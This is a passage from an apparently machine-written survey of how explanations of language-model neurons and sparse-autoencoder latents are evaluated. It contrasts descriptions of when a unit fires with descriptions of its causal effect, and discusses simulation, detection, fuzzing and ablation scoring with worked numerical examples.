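# Judging explanations of neurons by their causal effect on a model's output

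## What it means to explain a unit by its firing or by its effect

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network computes its answers. One common approach is to divide the network into small units and attach a short description to each. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples. A description can state which inputs the unit responds to or how the unit changes the network's output. These two kinds of description often agree, but when they differ, a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge the effect of removing or amplifying the unit.

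### Units inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, describes each block as an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer moves information between token positions, and the MLP layer works on each position separately. Each layer takes a linear projection of the vector as input and adds its result back to the vector, so the vector at each position is a running sum of everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last block, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score (a logit) for every token in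 the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

Neurons sit inside the MLP layers. For an incoming vector h̃, the layer computes

f(h̃W₁)W₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights and f is a nonlinear function. The intermediate vector f(h̃W₁) typically has four times as many entries as h̃, and each entry is one neuron. The number it takes at a given token is its activation, and Feldhus and Kopf count the neuron as having fired when that number is positive.

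By the same formula, a neuron with activation a adds a times one fixed row of W₂ to the residual stream. The row doesn't change after training, so the neuron always writes along the same direction, and the input determines only the size and sometimes the sign of what it adds. How much this addition affects the model's output also depends on what else the residual stream contains, because that changes how later layers respond to it.

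Many neurons fire on several unrelated kinds of input, which is called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo this. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called latents, drawn from a large set. Like a neuron, a latent has an activation on every token and corresponds to a fixed vector, so researchers can write explanations for both in the same way. We use "unit" to mean either a neuron or a latent.

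### How researchers usually write an explanation

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the older and much smaller GPT-2 XL, and most later work follows their method. A researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the unit's activation at every token, and selects the top-activating examples, which are the passages where the activation is highest. Some versions add a few passages with lower activations, as Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. A second language model is then given these passages, often with the activation printed beside each token, and proposes a phrase describing what they have in common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to SAE latents in *Automatically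 Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

The result is an activation-based description. The second model receives no information about the unit's downstream effects, so the description can cover them only by luck or guesswork. OpenAI's website summary of the work Bills and colleagues did there, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, listed this among the method's limitations at the time and gave the example of a neuron that fires on periods. Such a neuron might make a capital letter more likely at the start of the next word, or it might add one to a count of sentences. "Periods" would correctly describe its firing in both cases.

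### Two readings of "this neuron is about years"

The sentence "this neuron is about years" can mean that years make the neuron fire. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) makes this reading precise. It treats an explanation as standing for a set of strings, and the claim is that, over a set of test inputs, the neuron's activation is above zero if and only if the input belongs to that set. The claim fails if the neuron doesn't fire on "2001" or if it fires on "pizza".

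On the other reading, the neuron changes what the model predicts about years. Huang and colleagues' demanding version of this claim requires the neuron to be a causal mediator, meaning that it carries the information about *which* year from the input to the answer. A weaker version is also possible. If a neuron made every four-digit number more likely without carrying any information about which one is right, it would still be natural to call that an effect on years.

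Explaining a neuron by its firing can give a different answer from explaining it by its effect. For example, a neuron might fire on years in reference lists and raise the probability of a closing bracket. An explanation of its firing would mention years, but its effect is on punctuation. Another neuron might fire on phrases such as "founded in" and raise the probability of four-digit numbers. A description built from its top-activating examples might never mention years, even though the neuron promotes them.

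Both readings can be causal. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey of concept explanations, distinguishes two causal relations that a researcher can test: the input's effect on the neuron and the neuron's effect on the output. A researcher can test the first by deleting the year from a sentence, for example, and seeing whether the activation falls, and the second by changing the activation and seeing whether the prediction changes. Most activation-based descriptions rely only on similarities among the passages that make the unit fire, without either test.

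In neuroscience, a neuron's receptive field is the set of inputs to which it responds. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, used the term "projective field" for its connections to neurons at later stages of processing. They trained a small network to determine the curvature of surfaces from shaded images of simple geometrical shapes. Its units developed receptive fields much like those of neurons in the visual cortex that most researchers took for edge or bar detectors. Anyone who judged the network's units by their receptive fields alone would have mistaken them for edge or bar detectors too, so Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that one has to look at the projective field as well.

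Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a unit in a language model that fires mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business. When it is active, it amplifies the concept of war. Neither the firing nor the effect is a good explanation alone, because "competitive business text" leaves out what the unit promotes, and "war" wrongly suggests that the unit is active in battlefield reports. Together they make it fairly clear that the unit promotes the concept of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war".

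Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-side and output-side descriptions by hand for 100 SAE latents of Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. For the output side, they multiplied each latent's vector by the unembedding matrix and had a language model describe the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output-side description was a more general version of the input-side one. The remaining 13% showed no clear relation. These shares may not hold for latents in general, because the comparison included only descriptions that had already passed tests of both firing and effect.

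### Encoded information and used information

The same gap appears in research that starts from a concept and looks for the neurons that hold it. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property of a word, such as its tense, from the model's internal vector for that word. If the probe succeeds, the vector encodes the property. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) objects that the rest of the network may never use that information.

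Antverg and Belinkov define a model's use of information by a test. They split the model at some layer into a first part E and a second part D, so that a word w has the internal vector h = E(w) and the model's prediction is D(h). They then alter a few chosen neurons in h to get h′. If D(h′) differs from D(h), D uses the information that the change affected. They add a stricter condition because a crude enough change will break any prediction. If the neurons encode tense, the change should turn "sleeps" into "slept", altering the tense but keeping the same dictionary word.

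Antverg and Belinkov applied both standards to multilingual BERT, counting each of the 768 entries in its internal vectors as a neuron. They compared several methods of ranking these neurons by relevance to a grammatical property. One method, Gaussian, picks neurons by how well a probabilistic classifier performs with them. Another, Probeless, trains no classifier and ranks neurons by how far their average values differ between, for example, singular and plural words. In the probing tests, the Gaussian classifier generally had the highest accuracy, and Probeless usually scored below the other methods. But when they changed the top-ranked neurons and looked at the model's predictions, Probeless had a larger effect than Gaussian. For grammatical number in Spanish, at layer 12, changing 80 neurons from the Probeless ranking gave the right word in the wrong number for 40% of predictions. Changing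 140 neurons from the Gaussian ranking did so for 16%.

The Gaussian method's lead in probing seems to have come partly from its classifier, which tended to memorize words, so the difference between encoded and used information does not fully explain the reversal. The experiment also changes neurons in groups, so it gives little evidence about any single neuron. Still, Antverg and Belinkov found that encoded and used information overlap only partly, which makes encoding poor proof of use. Huang and colleagues apply this distinction to written explanations, noting that checking whether a neuron fires on the right strings tests only what it encodes.

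### Contribution on a single input

A unit's effect on one particular input depends on two quantities, its activation and how strongly the output responds to that activation. Choose some output y, for instance the logit of the token "war", and suppose that on input x it depends on the unit in a straight line:

y(x) = r(x) + a(x)g(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, g(x) is the downstream sensitivity (how much y rises when the activation rises by one), and r(x) is everything that does not depend on the unit. The unit's contribution is then

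c(x) = a(x)g(x)

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, describe contribution in the older vocabulary, as the composition of a unit's receptive field with its projective field. (Their own method goes on to look for groups of units that contribute together.)

Suppose a unit has activations of 10, 6 and 2 on three inputs, and the output's sensitivities to the unit are 0.1, 0.5 and 4. Multiplying each activation by its sensitivity gives contributions of 1, 3 and 8, so the unit contributes least on the input where it fires most strongly. A researcher who collected top-activating examples would begin with the first input and might never reach the third, where the unit contributes most. These numbers are invented and show only that such a reversal is possible. How often it happens in real models has to be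 measured.

Melander and colleagues point out that activations in the image classifier they study cannot be negative, but contributions can. A highly active unit may therefore be lowering an output, which cannot be inferred from its activation.

### Ways of measuring the effect

Researchers mainly measure a unit's effect by intervening on it while the model runs, or by using gradients to estimate what an intervention would do. The three-input example shows how much the results can differ even in the simplest case.

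| Input | Activation | Sensitivity | Contribution | Fall in output, zero ablation | Fall in output, mean ablation | Rise in output, steering to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | −16 | 32 |

Ablation means replacing the unit's activation with a reference value and measuring how the output changes. If the reference is zero, the output falls from r(x) + a(x)g(x) to r(x). This drop, a(x)g(x), equals the unit's contribution because the output depends linearly on the activation. If the reference is the mean activation, which is 6 here, the drop is (a(x) − 6)g(x). On the third input, the output rises by 16 because ablation triples the activation.

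An interchange intervention runs the model on one input but sets the unit to the activation it has on another. Giving the third input the activation from the first raises its output by 32, while the reverse swap lowers the first input's output by only 0.8. Huang and colleagues use such swaps to test mediation. For example, a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron set to its value on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron alone carries the year, the model should answer 2001.

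Steering holds the unit at a chosen value, usually a high one, while the model runs. In the example, steering to 10 has no effect on the first input, where the activation is already 10, but a large effect on the third. Steering therefore shows the effect the unit would have at the chosen value, even if the unit doesn't reach that value on the given input.

Attribution estimates how much of an output is due to a unit on a given input, usually without an intervention. The simplest version multiplies the unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. In the example the gradient is g(x), so attribution again gives 1, 3 and 8. Attribution and ablation can differ when the output is a nonlinear function of the activation. Suppose the output rises one for one with the activation up to 4 and then stays flat. At an activation of 10, zero ablation lowers the output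 by 4, but the attribution is zero because the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients, the variant that Melander and colleagues use as their standard, addresses this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual value.

Researchers disagree about which of these quantities an explanation should be judged by. Bills and colleagues test whether it predicts when the unit fires. Huang and colleagues and Gur-Arieh and colleagues also test whether it predicts the result of an intervention, though they choose different interventions. Melander and colleagues would explain units by their contributions from the start. At the end of their paper, Huang and colleagues lean towards the more sceptical view that single neurons may be the wrong thing to explain, and that causal explanations should be about groups of neurons.

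## The view that an explanation should predict when a unit fires

Most tests of an explanation check only whether it predicts when the unit fires. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) state in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that the explanation should approximate, in terms a person can understand, the function that maps an input to the unit's activation.

There are good reasons to judge an explanation by how well it predicts activations. A unit has one activation at each token of a text, whereas its effect depends on which output the researcher measures and how they intervene. Collecting activations also takes little compute, since one run of the model over a text gives the activation of every unit at every token. Finally, recording activations changes nothing in the model, whereas an intervention may put later layers into a state that no real text would produce, making it unclear how far the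 result applies to the model's normal operation.

Some uses of a unit depend only on when it fires. Suppose a company triggers an alert whenever a certain latent fires, to catch people asking its chatbot about making explosives. The company needs to know which requests make the latent fire. The latent's influence on the chatbot's answer doesn't change whether the alert works.

### Simulation scoring

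Bills and colleagues at OpenAI quantified this standard with the simulation score. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the method in *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-4 wrote each explanation from the neuron's 20 top-activating texts out of 50,000. Bills and colleagues then gave the explanation to a simulator, also GPT-4, which predicted the neuron's activation at each token of an evaluation text. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

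Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 9, 0 and 1. A simulator that predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 scores 0.99. If it also predicts 10 for the last token, its score falls to 0.70. A false prediction therefore lowers the score considerably, provided the evaluation texts include a token that triggers it.

Choosing the texts on which to score an explanation is difficult because most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain hardly any activations. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, a method usually called top-and-random scoring. Even on this mixture, the average score for neurons in layer 10 was only 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, while the vast majority scored poorly.

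Bills and colleagues checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations. They also fed simulated activations back into the model and found the correlation a reasonable substitute for that test, which takes more compute.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute with SAEs, which can have more than 100,000 latents each. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues replaced it with simpler tasks that treat an explanation as a classifier, sorting texts into those that make the latent fire and those that don't. They argue that because a latent is inactive on almost all text, most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it fires at all, so a yes-or-no prediction captures most of what a simulator would.

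An explanation used as a classifier can be too broad or too narrow. The research group EleutherAI illustrated both errors with a latent that fires on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad. It has high recall, because it covers most of the text on which the latent fires, but low precision, because much of the text it covers does not make the latent fire. The explanation "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall.

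Detection works on whole passages. For the first version, EleutherAI sorted the passages that made a latent fire into ten groups by activation strength, drew five from each group, and added twenty random passages on which the latent did not fire. A judge model was given the explanation and five of these passages at a time, and had to pick out the ones on which the latent fired.

Fuzzing tests explanations on individual tokens. The researchers took seven activating passages from each of the ten groups. In five of each seven they marked the tokens on which the latent fired, and in the other two they marked tokens on which it did not fire. The judge had to say which passages were marked correctly. An explanation that names the right token but leaves out the context it needs can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

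Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. With Llama 70B as the judge, Paulo and colleagues put the cost per 100,000 latents at $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. They also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

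Paulo and colleagues tested explanations on passages drawn from every level of activation. They found that explanations written only from top-activating examples were concise and specific but did badly on passages where the latent fired weakly. Testing only on top-activating examples would not have revealed this weakness.

The silent passages are a weaker part of the design. A random passage seldom contains the word "stop", so a judge using the overbroad explanation would rarely make a mistake on one. EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision and suggested drawing them from passages that activate latents with similar vectors, but its first attempt did not properly handle latents that fire together. In these early experiments, the judge also failed almost completely on the wrongly marked passages in fuzzing, even though the researchers had chosen the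 wrong tokens at random.

### Which scores can detect a bad explanation

Oikarinen and colleagues studied this weakness in general. Their framework, NeuronEval, reduces a test to two lists of numbers and a formula that compares them to produce a score. The first list contains the unit's activation on each input in a dataset. The second records whether the concept named in the explanation is present in each input, or the probability that it is. Methods from 19 earlier studies fit this pattern, including simulation scoring, where the simulator's predictions make up the second list.

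They illustrate the choice of formula with a neuron that fires only on pets and a dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table includes a third formula, intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of pictures where the neuron fires and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
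|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall cannot separate "pet" from "animal", and precision cannot separate "pet" from "dog". Only IoU gives "pet" alone the top score.

Two sanity checks extend the example to any formula. The Missing Labels Test starts from the correct concept and removes a random half of its positive labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The Extra Labels Test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. Either change should lower the score. Oikarinen and colleagues applied both tests to real neurons from vision and language models and to simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A formula passes if the score drops noticeably for more than 90% of the neurons in every version of the tests.

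Of 18 formulas, five passed: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), IoU (intersection over union), and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed the Extra Labels Test because its score did not drop for any neuron. This is a problem for a common form of human evaluation, in which people look at top-activating examples and say whether the explanation fits, because it measures only recall. Balanced accuracy and AUC (the chance that an activating input gets a higher concept value than a silent one) also failed to penalize concepts that were too broad. Precision failed to penalize ones that were too narrow, and plain accuracy failed both tests.

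Most of these failures occur because units fire rarely. Suppose a unit fires on 100 of a million inputs, and an explanation covers those 100 and 100 others. Balanced accuracy averages the share of activating inputs that the explanation covers, which is 100%, and the share of silent inputs that it leaves out, which is 99.99%. The score is almost perfect, although half of the explanation's predictions of firing are wrong. F1 is only 0.67. SAE latents are designed to fire rarely, and EleutherAI used balanced accuracy to summarize its detection and fuzzing results.

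Sampling can also make a good formula fail. Correlation passed when Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it over all inputs, but it failed the Extra Labels Test when half the sample came from top-activating examples, as in top-and-random scoring. They present tests like this one as a minimum requirement, so passing them does not prove that a score is good. They also tested the formulas on neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and measured how reliably each ranked correct explanations above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored highest at 0.88, while the top-and-random version scored 0.66.

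Applying a better formula with human raters is expensive because people would have to label the whole dataset for every concept. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates a cost of about $600 for one explanation of one neuron. The paper's method is to show raters mainly the images that affect the correlation most, which a cheap image model helps to find, and to reweight the answers afterwards. Combined with a statistical correction for raters' mistakes, this cut the cost of a whole study from $108,000 to $720. The later conference version, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), reports correlations of only about 0.2 at best for explanations of vision neurons. Recent methods that use language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they concentrate on top-activating images and produce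 explanations that are too specific.

### Testing high-scoring explanations on chosen inputs

Huang and colleagues tested whether a high simulation score means that an explanation predicts firing. They took a random sample of 300 from the about 1,700 GPT-2 XL explanations that scored at least 0.8. They looked directly for both kinds of error in what they call the observational mode.

To find inputs on which the neuron fails to fire when it should, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To find inputs on which it fires unexpectedly, they searched a large corpus for token sequences that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

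On average, the explanations had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. So the neurons did not fire on about a third of the inputs that their explanations covered, and half of the inputs on which they did fire were not covered. One neuron with the explanation "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on 1959 in a sentence about Castro but not on 2003 in another sentence. Another, whose explanation was days of the week, fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday. With these error rates, the monitor described earlier would miss about a third of the cases, and half of its alerts would be false.

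The explanations were still much better than chance, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of zero. But the simulation score did not predict which of them were good, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. All 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation over such a narrow range is weak evidence about whether the score can separate good explanations from terrible ones. It does suggest that, among the explanations a user would trust most, those with higher scores are no more reliable.

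Huang and colleagues explain how a faulty explanation can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about half of what it covers. Bills and colleagues computed the score from ten texts, five with top activations and five random. The top-activating texts all contain "2000", so only a random text can reveal the error, and it has to contain "2001". If a fraction p of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

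1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is one in a thousand, the score would miss the error in about 99.5% of draws. Huang and colleagues avoid this by generating test sentences from the explanation, so about half would contain "2001".

Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as firing, which is strict because GPT-4 wrote the explanations from the strongest activations. Some of the unexpected firings may therefore be weak ones that the explanations weren't meant to cover. This doesn't account for the neuron's failure to fire on "Thursday". The results also don't count against judging explanations by when a neuron fires, since Huang and colleagues judge them the same way, with better-chosen inputs.

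### How much the pipeline moves the score

Automated scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the unit. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much each SAE latent's score changed when they varied the text corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the language model that writes the explanation, and the wording of the explanation. They tested latents from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using about 250 latents per experiment.

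The table reports the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means that every latent keeps its score whatever the researcher changes. Values below 0.5 count as poor, and estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no consistency. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
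|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording an explanation makes little difference to its simulation or detection score, but drawing a new random set of examples largely changes how the latents rank. The ten latents with the best simulation or detection scores on one draw overlapped with the best ten on another about as much as expected by chance. The averages over all latents were much steadier. On Pythia, for instance, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora.

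Some of the variation between corpora may be real, because a latent can respond to one thing in Wikipedia articles and another in program code. But this cannot explain the effect of redrawing examples from the same corpus. The values could also be low because the latents are all about equally easy to explain, which would leave few stable differences between them. In either case, a single latent's score from a single draw is weak evidence about that latent.

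The problem also affects comparisons between SAEs, a common use of these scores. The four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variation than the type of SAE did, on every score and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Paulo and Belrose (2026) raise a related objection in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, that such scores make it hard to separate the quality of the latents from the quality of the explaining and judging.

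### An agent with causal tools

More thorough investigation should raise scores based on firing if those scores favour explanations that are right about the unit as a whole. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested this in a post on the forum LessWrong. They began by judging explanations of 50 latents from a Gemma-2 2B SAE, produced by Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the pipeline described above. Nineteen explanations failed their criteria. Seven of these described an input pattern although the latent was better understood by its effect on the output.

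They then built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could write test sentences, look up which tokens a latent promotes, and steer the model. They compared its explanations of 27 latents with Delphi's and with those of human interpretability researchers, who could also steer the model. In their summary, they report scores of 82% for the agent, 84% for Delphi and 58% for the humans. The human score is not comparable with the other two, because it measures detection alone, while the others are averages of three scores. The third of these, embedding, uses a text-embedding model to check whether an explanation is closer to passages that activate the latent than to passages that don't.

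| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The agent rarely steered, so its results don't show that causal tests fail to improve explanations. Parkhamchuk and Payne think it rarely steered because steering results didn't improve its detection or fuzzing scores. Even a perfect account of a latent's effect would have raised those scores only if it also helped the judge predict when the latent fires. For one latent, a human's explanation that it anticipates a next token related to applications scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input pattern scored 85.5%.

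The humans' low scores are also poor evidence that their explanations were worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne had asked for explanations that covered edge cases and downstream effects, and the judge seems to have had trouble applying the longer ones. On one latent, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%, while a human explanation that added "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. The human additions may have been wrong, but a judge confused by qualifications would produce the same result.

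Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that all the methods may be near a ceiling set by the SAE, because many latents have no clean one-sentence explanation. They call their evidence for this weak, and 27 latents from one layer could hardly provide strong evidence. Their clearest finding is that a higher score did not require a better investigation. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent.

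### Two units with the same activations

Better sampling and judges could fix many of these problems, but a score in NeuronEval would still depend only on the unit's activations and the labels for the explanation. If two units have the same activations, any explanation gets the same score for both.

Such a pair is easy to construct. Suppose neurons A and B in the same layer have identical incoming weights, so their activations are equal on every input. A writes along a direction w that makes the token "war" more likely, and B writes along −w. When both have activation a, A adds aw to the residual stream and B adds −aw. Removing A makes "war" less likely and removing B makes it more likely, but removing both changes nothing because their additions cancel.

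"Fires on competitive business text" could score perfectly as an explanation of both neurons on every measure in this section. A monitor built on either neuron would give the same alerts. But someone trying to stop the model from talking about war would need to know which neuron to remove, and they couldn't learn that from any amount of data on when the neurons fire.

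## Testing effect claims by replacing or swapping activations

To test whether an explanation's mistakes affect the model's output, a researcher can have a simulator predict the unit's activations from the explanation, then run the model with these predictions in place of the real activations. Any change in the output comes from the mistakes. A researcher can also swap a unit's activation between two inputs to test a very different claim, that the model's answer will change as the explanation implies.

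### Ablation scoring

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used the first method and called it ablation scoring. GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activations as in simulation scoring. The researchers then compare three versions of GPT-2 XL's output on the same text: one with the real activations, one with the simulated activations, and one with the neuron held at its mean. Atkinson and Feucht give the score as

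1 − E[D(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] / E[D(m(x, n = μ), m(x))]

Here m(x) is the model's normal output on text x, meaning its next-token probabilities at every position. Setting n = s(x) replaces neuron n's activations with its simulated activations, and setting n = μ replaces them with its mean activation. E is the average over texts, and D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averaged over positions.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are. It compares each of them with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

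JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The sums run over all tokens in the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if no token has a positive probability in both.

An explanation therefore scores 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, 0 if they change it as much as holding the neuron at its mean would, and less than 0 if they change it more.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on two texts and zero on thousands of others, so its mean activation is close to zero. On both texts, the model's main candidates for the next token are "war" and "peace".

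| Text | Probability of "war", real activation | Probability of "war", neuron at its mean | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.147 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.007 |

One explanation correctly predicts only the firing on the first text, and another only the firing on the second, so both have a correlation of about 0.71 with the real activations. But the first explanation's ablation score is 1 − 0.007/0.154, or 0.95, while the second's is 1 − 0.147/0.154, or 0.05.

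Ablation scoring thus weights each error in predicted firing by how much it affects the model's output. The score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much the neuron matters overall. An explanation can score 1 even if the neuron has only a tiny effect on every text.

The explanation also still describes only the neuron's activations. In the earlier example, neurons A and B have the same activations but opposite effects on "war". A perfect description of those activations would have an ablation score of 1 for both neurons, because the researcher changes only the activation and leaves the outgoing weights, which determine its effect, unchanged.

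An explanation could even include a false statement about the neuron's effect without scoring lower. Suppose someone described neuron A as "fires on competitive business text and makes the model talk about peace". A simulator could use the first half to predict the activations and ignore the second. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises this objection to a related test, in which one network describes an internal vector in words and another tries to recover the vector from the description. The paper argues that a sentence can be enough to recover the vector and still be false about the vector's role in producing the output.

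Bills and colleagues mostly reported correlation scores as a proxy for ablation scores, because correlation takes less compute. A proxy can rank explanations well even if its scores are much higher or lower than the ones it replaces. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) note in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that most of the GPT-4 explanations had ablation scores very close to zero on randomly chosen texts. They then compared correlation and ablation scores in image classifiers.

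### Linear explanations of vision neurons

Oikarinen and Weng wanted to explain a neuron's weaker activations as well as its strongest ones. They describe each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. If the concepts are "dog" and "pet", the simulated activation on image x is

s(x) = w₁P(dog | x) + w₂P(pet | x)

where P(dog | x) is the probability that the image contains a dog, and w₁ and w₂ are weights fitted to the neuron's real activations.

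Their method starts with a long list of concepts. The probability that each concept appears in an image comes either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. A regression picks out promising concepts, and a search then adds them to the explanation one at a time. The search stops at ten concepts, or earlier if adding another would raise the correlation with the neuron's activations by 0.02 or less. For the image classifier ResNet-50, the explanations averaged between four and five concepts. One neuron responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, which earlier methods had missed.

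Oikarinen and Weng scored the explanations on 10,000 images not used for fitting, with a different SigLIP model as the simulator. They adapted ablation scoring by replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the absolute change in the classifier's loss. The loss is higher when the classifier gives the correct class a lower probability. The table gives average scores for neurons in the last layer before the classifier's output. Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect are earlier methods that focus on the highest activations. The last column is a rough estimate of the ablation score from the average correlation alone.

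| Method | Correlation | Ablation score | Estimate from correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Linear, from labels | 0.292 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Linear, from SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.073 | 0.074 |

The best linear explanations scored 0.073, more than three times as high as any earlier method but still close to the score for always predicting the mean.

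The estimate shows why a moderate correlation can go with such a low ablation score. If simulated activations have a correlation of ρ with the real ones, and the researcher scales them as well as possible, their typical error is √(1 − ρ²) times the error from always predicting the mean. Suppose the change in loss is proportional to the error in the activation. The ablation score should then be about

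1 − √(1 − ρ²) ≈ ρ²/2

With a correlation of 0.377, the error of the simulated activations is about 93% of the error from using the mean activation, so the estimated ablation score is only 0.07. Oikarinen and Weng also found a clear quadratic relationship between correlation and ablation score across explanations. The estimate is too low for the earlier methods, perhaps because a few well-explained neurons raise the average ablation score more than the average correlation.

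For these neurons, ablation scoring seems to have added little to correlation. This supports using correlation as a proxy, but the choice of layer may have contributed to the agreement. ResNet-50 averages the activations of its last layer over the image and multiplies them by fixed weights to get a score for each class. A given change in activation therefore changes the class scores by the same amount on every image. In an earlier layer, the effect of the same change can vary much more between inputs, so ablation and correlation scores could differ more.

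The low scores could be due to poor explanations, a poor simulator, or neurons with no simple explanation. Oikarinen and Weng think the neurons account for a large part of the problem, but their experiment doesn't separate the three causes. The scores also depend on how the simulated activations are scaled. Oikarinen and Weng chose a multiplier and an offset that maximized the ablation score on separate images. With the simpler rule that Bills and colleagues had used, the best average score fell from 0.073 to 0.060, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

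### Replacing a whole layer's activations

If explanations capture when units fire, a researcher should be able to use them to replace many units at once and still have a working model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They first replaced the layer's MLP with a transcoder, a network built like an SAE but trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 latents. On each token, it kept the 32 with the highest activations and set the rest to zero.

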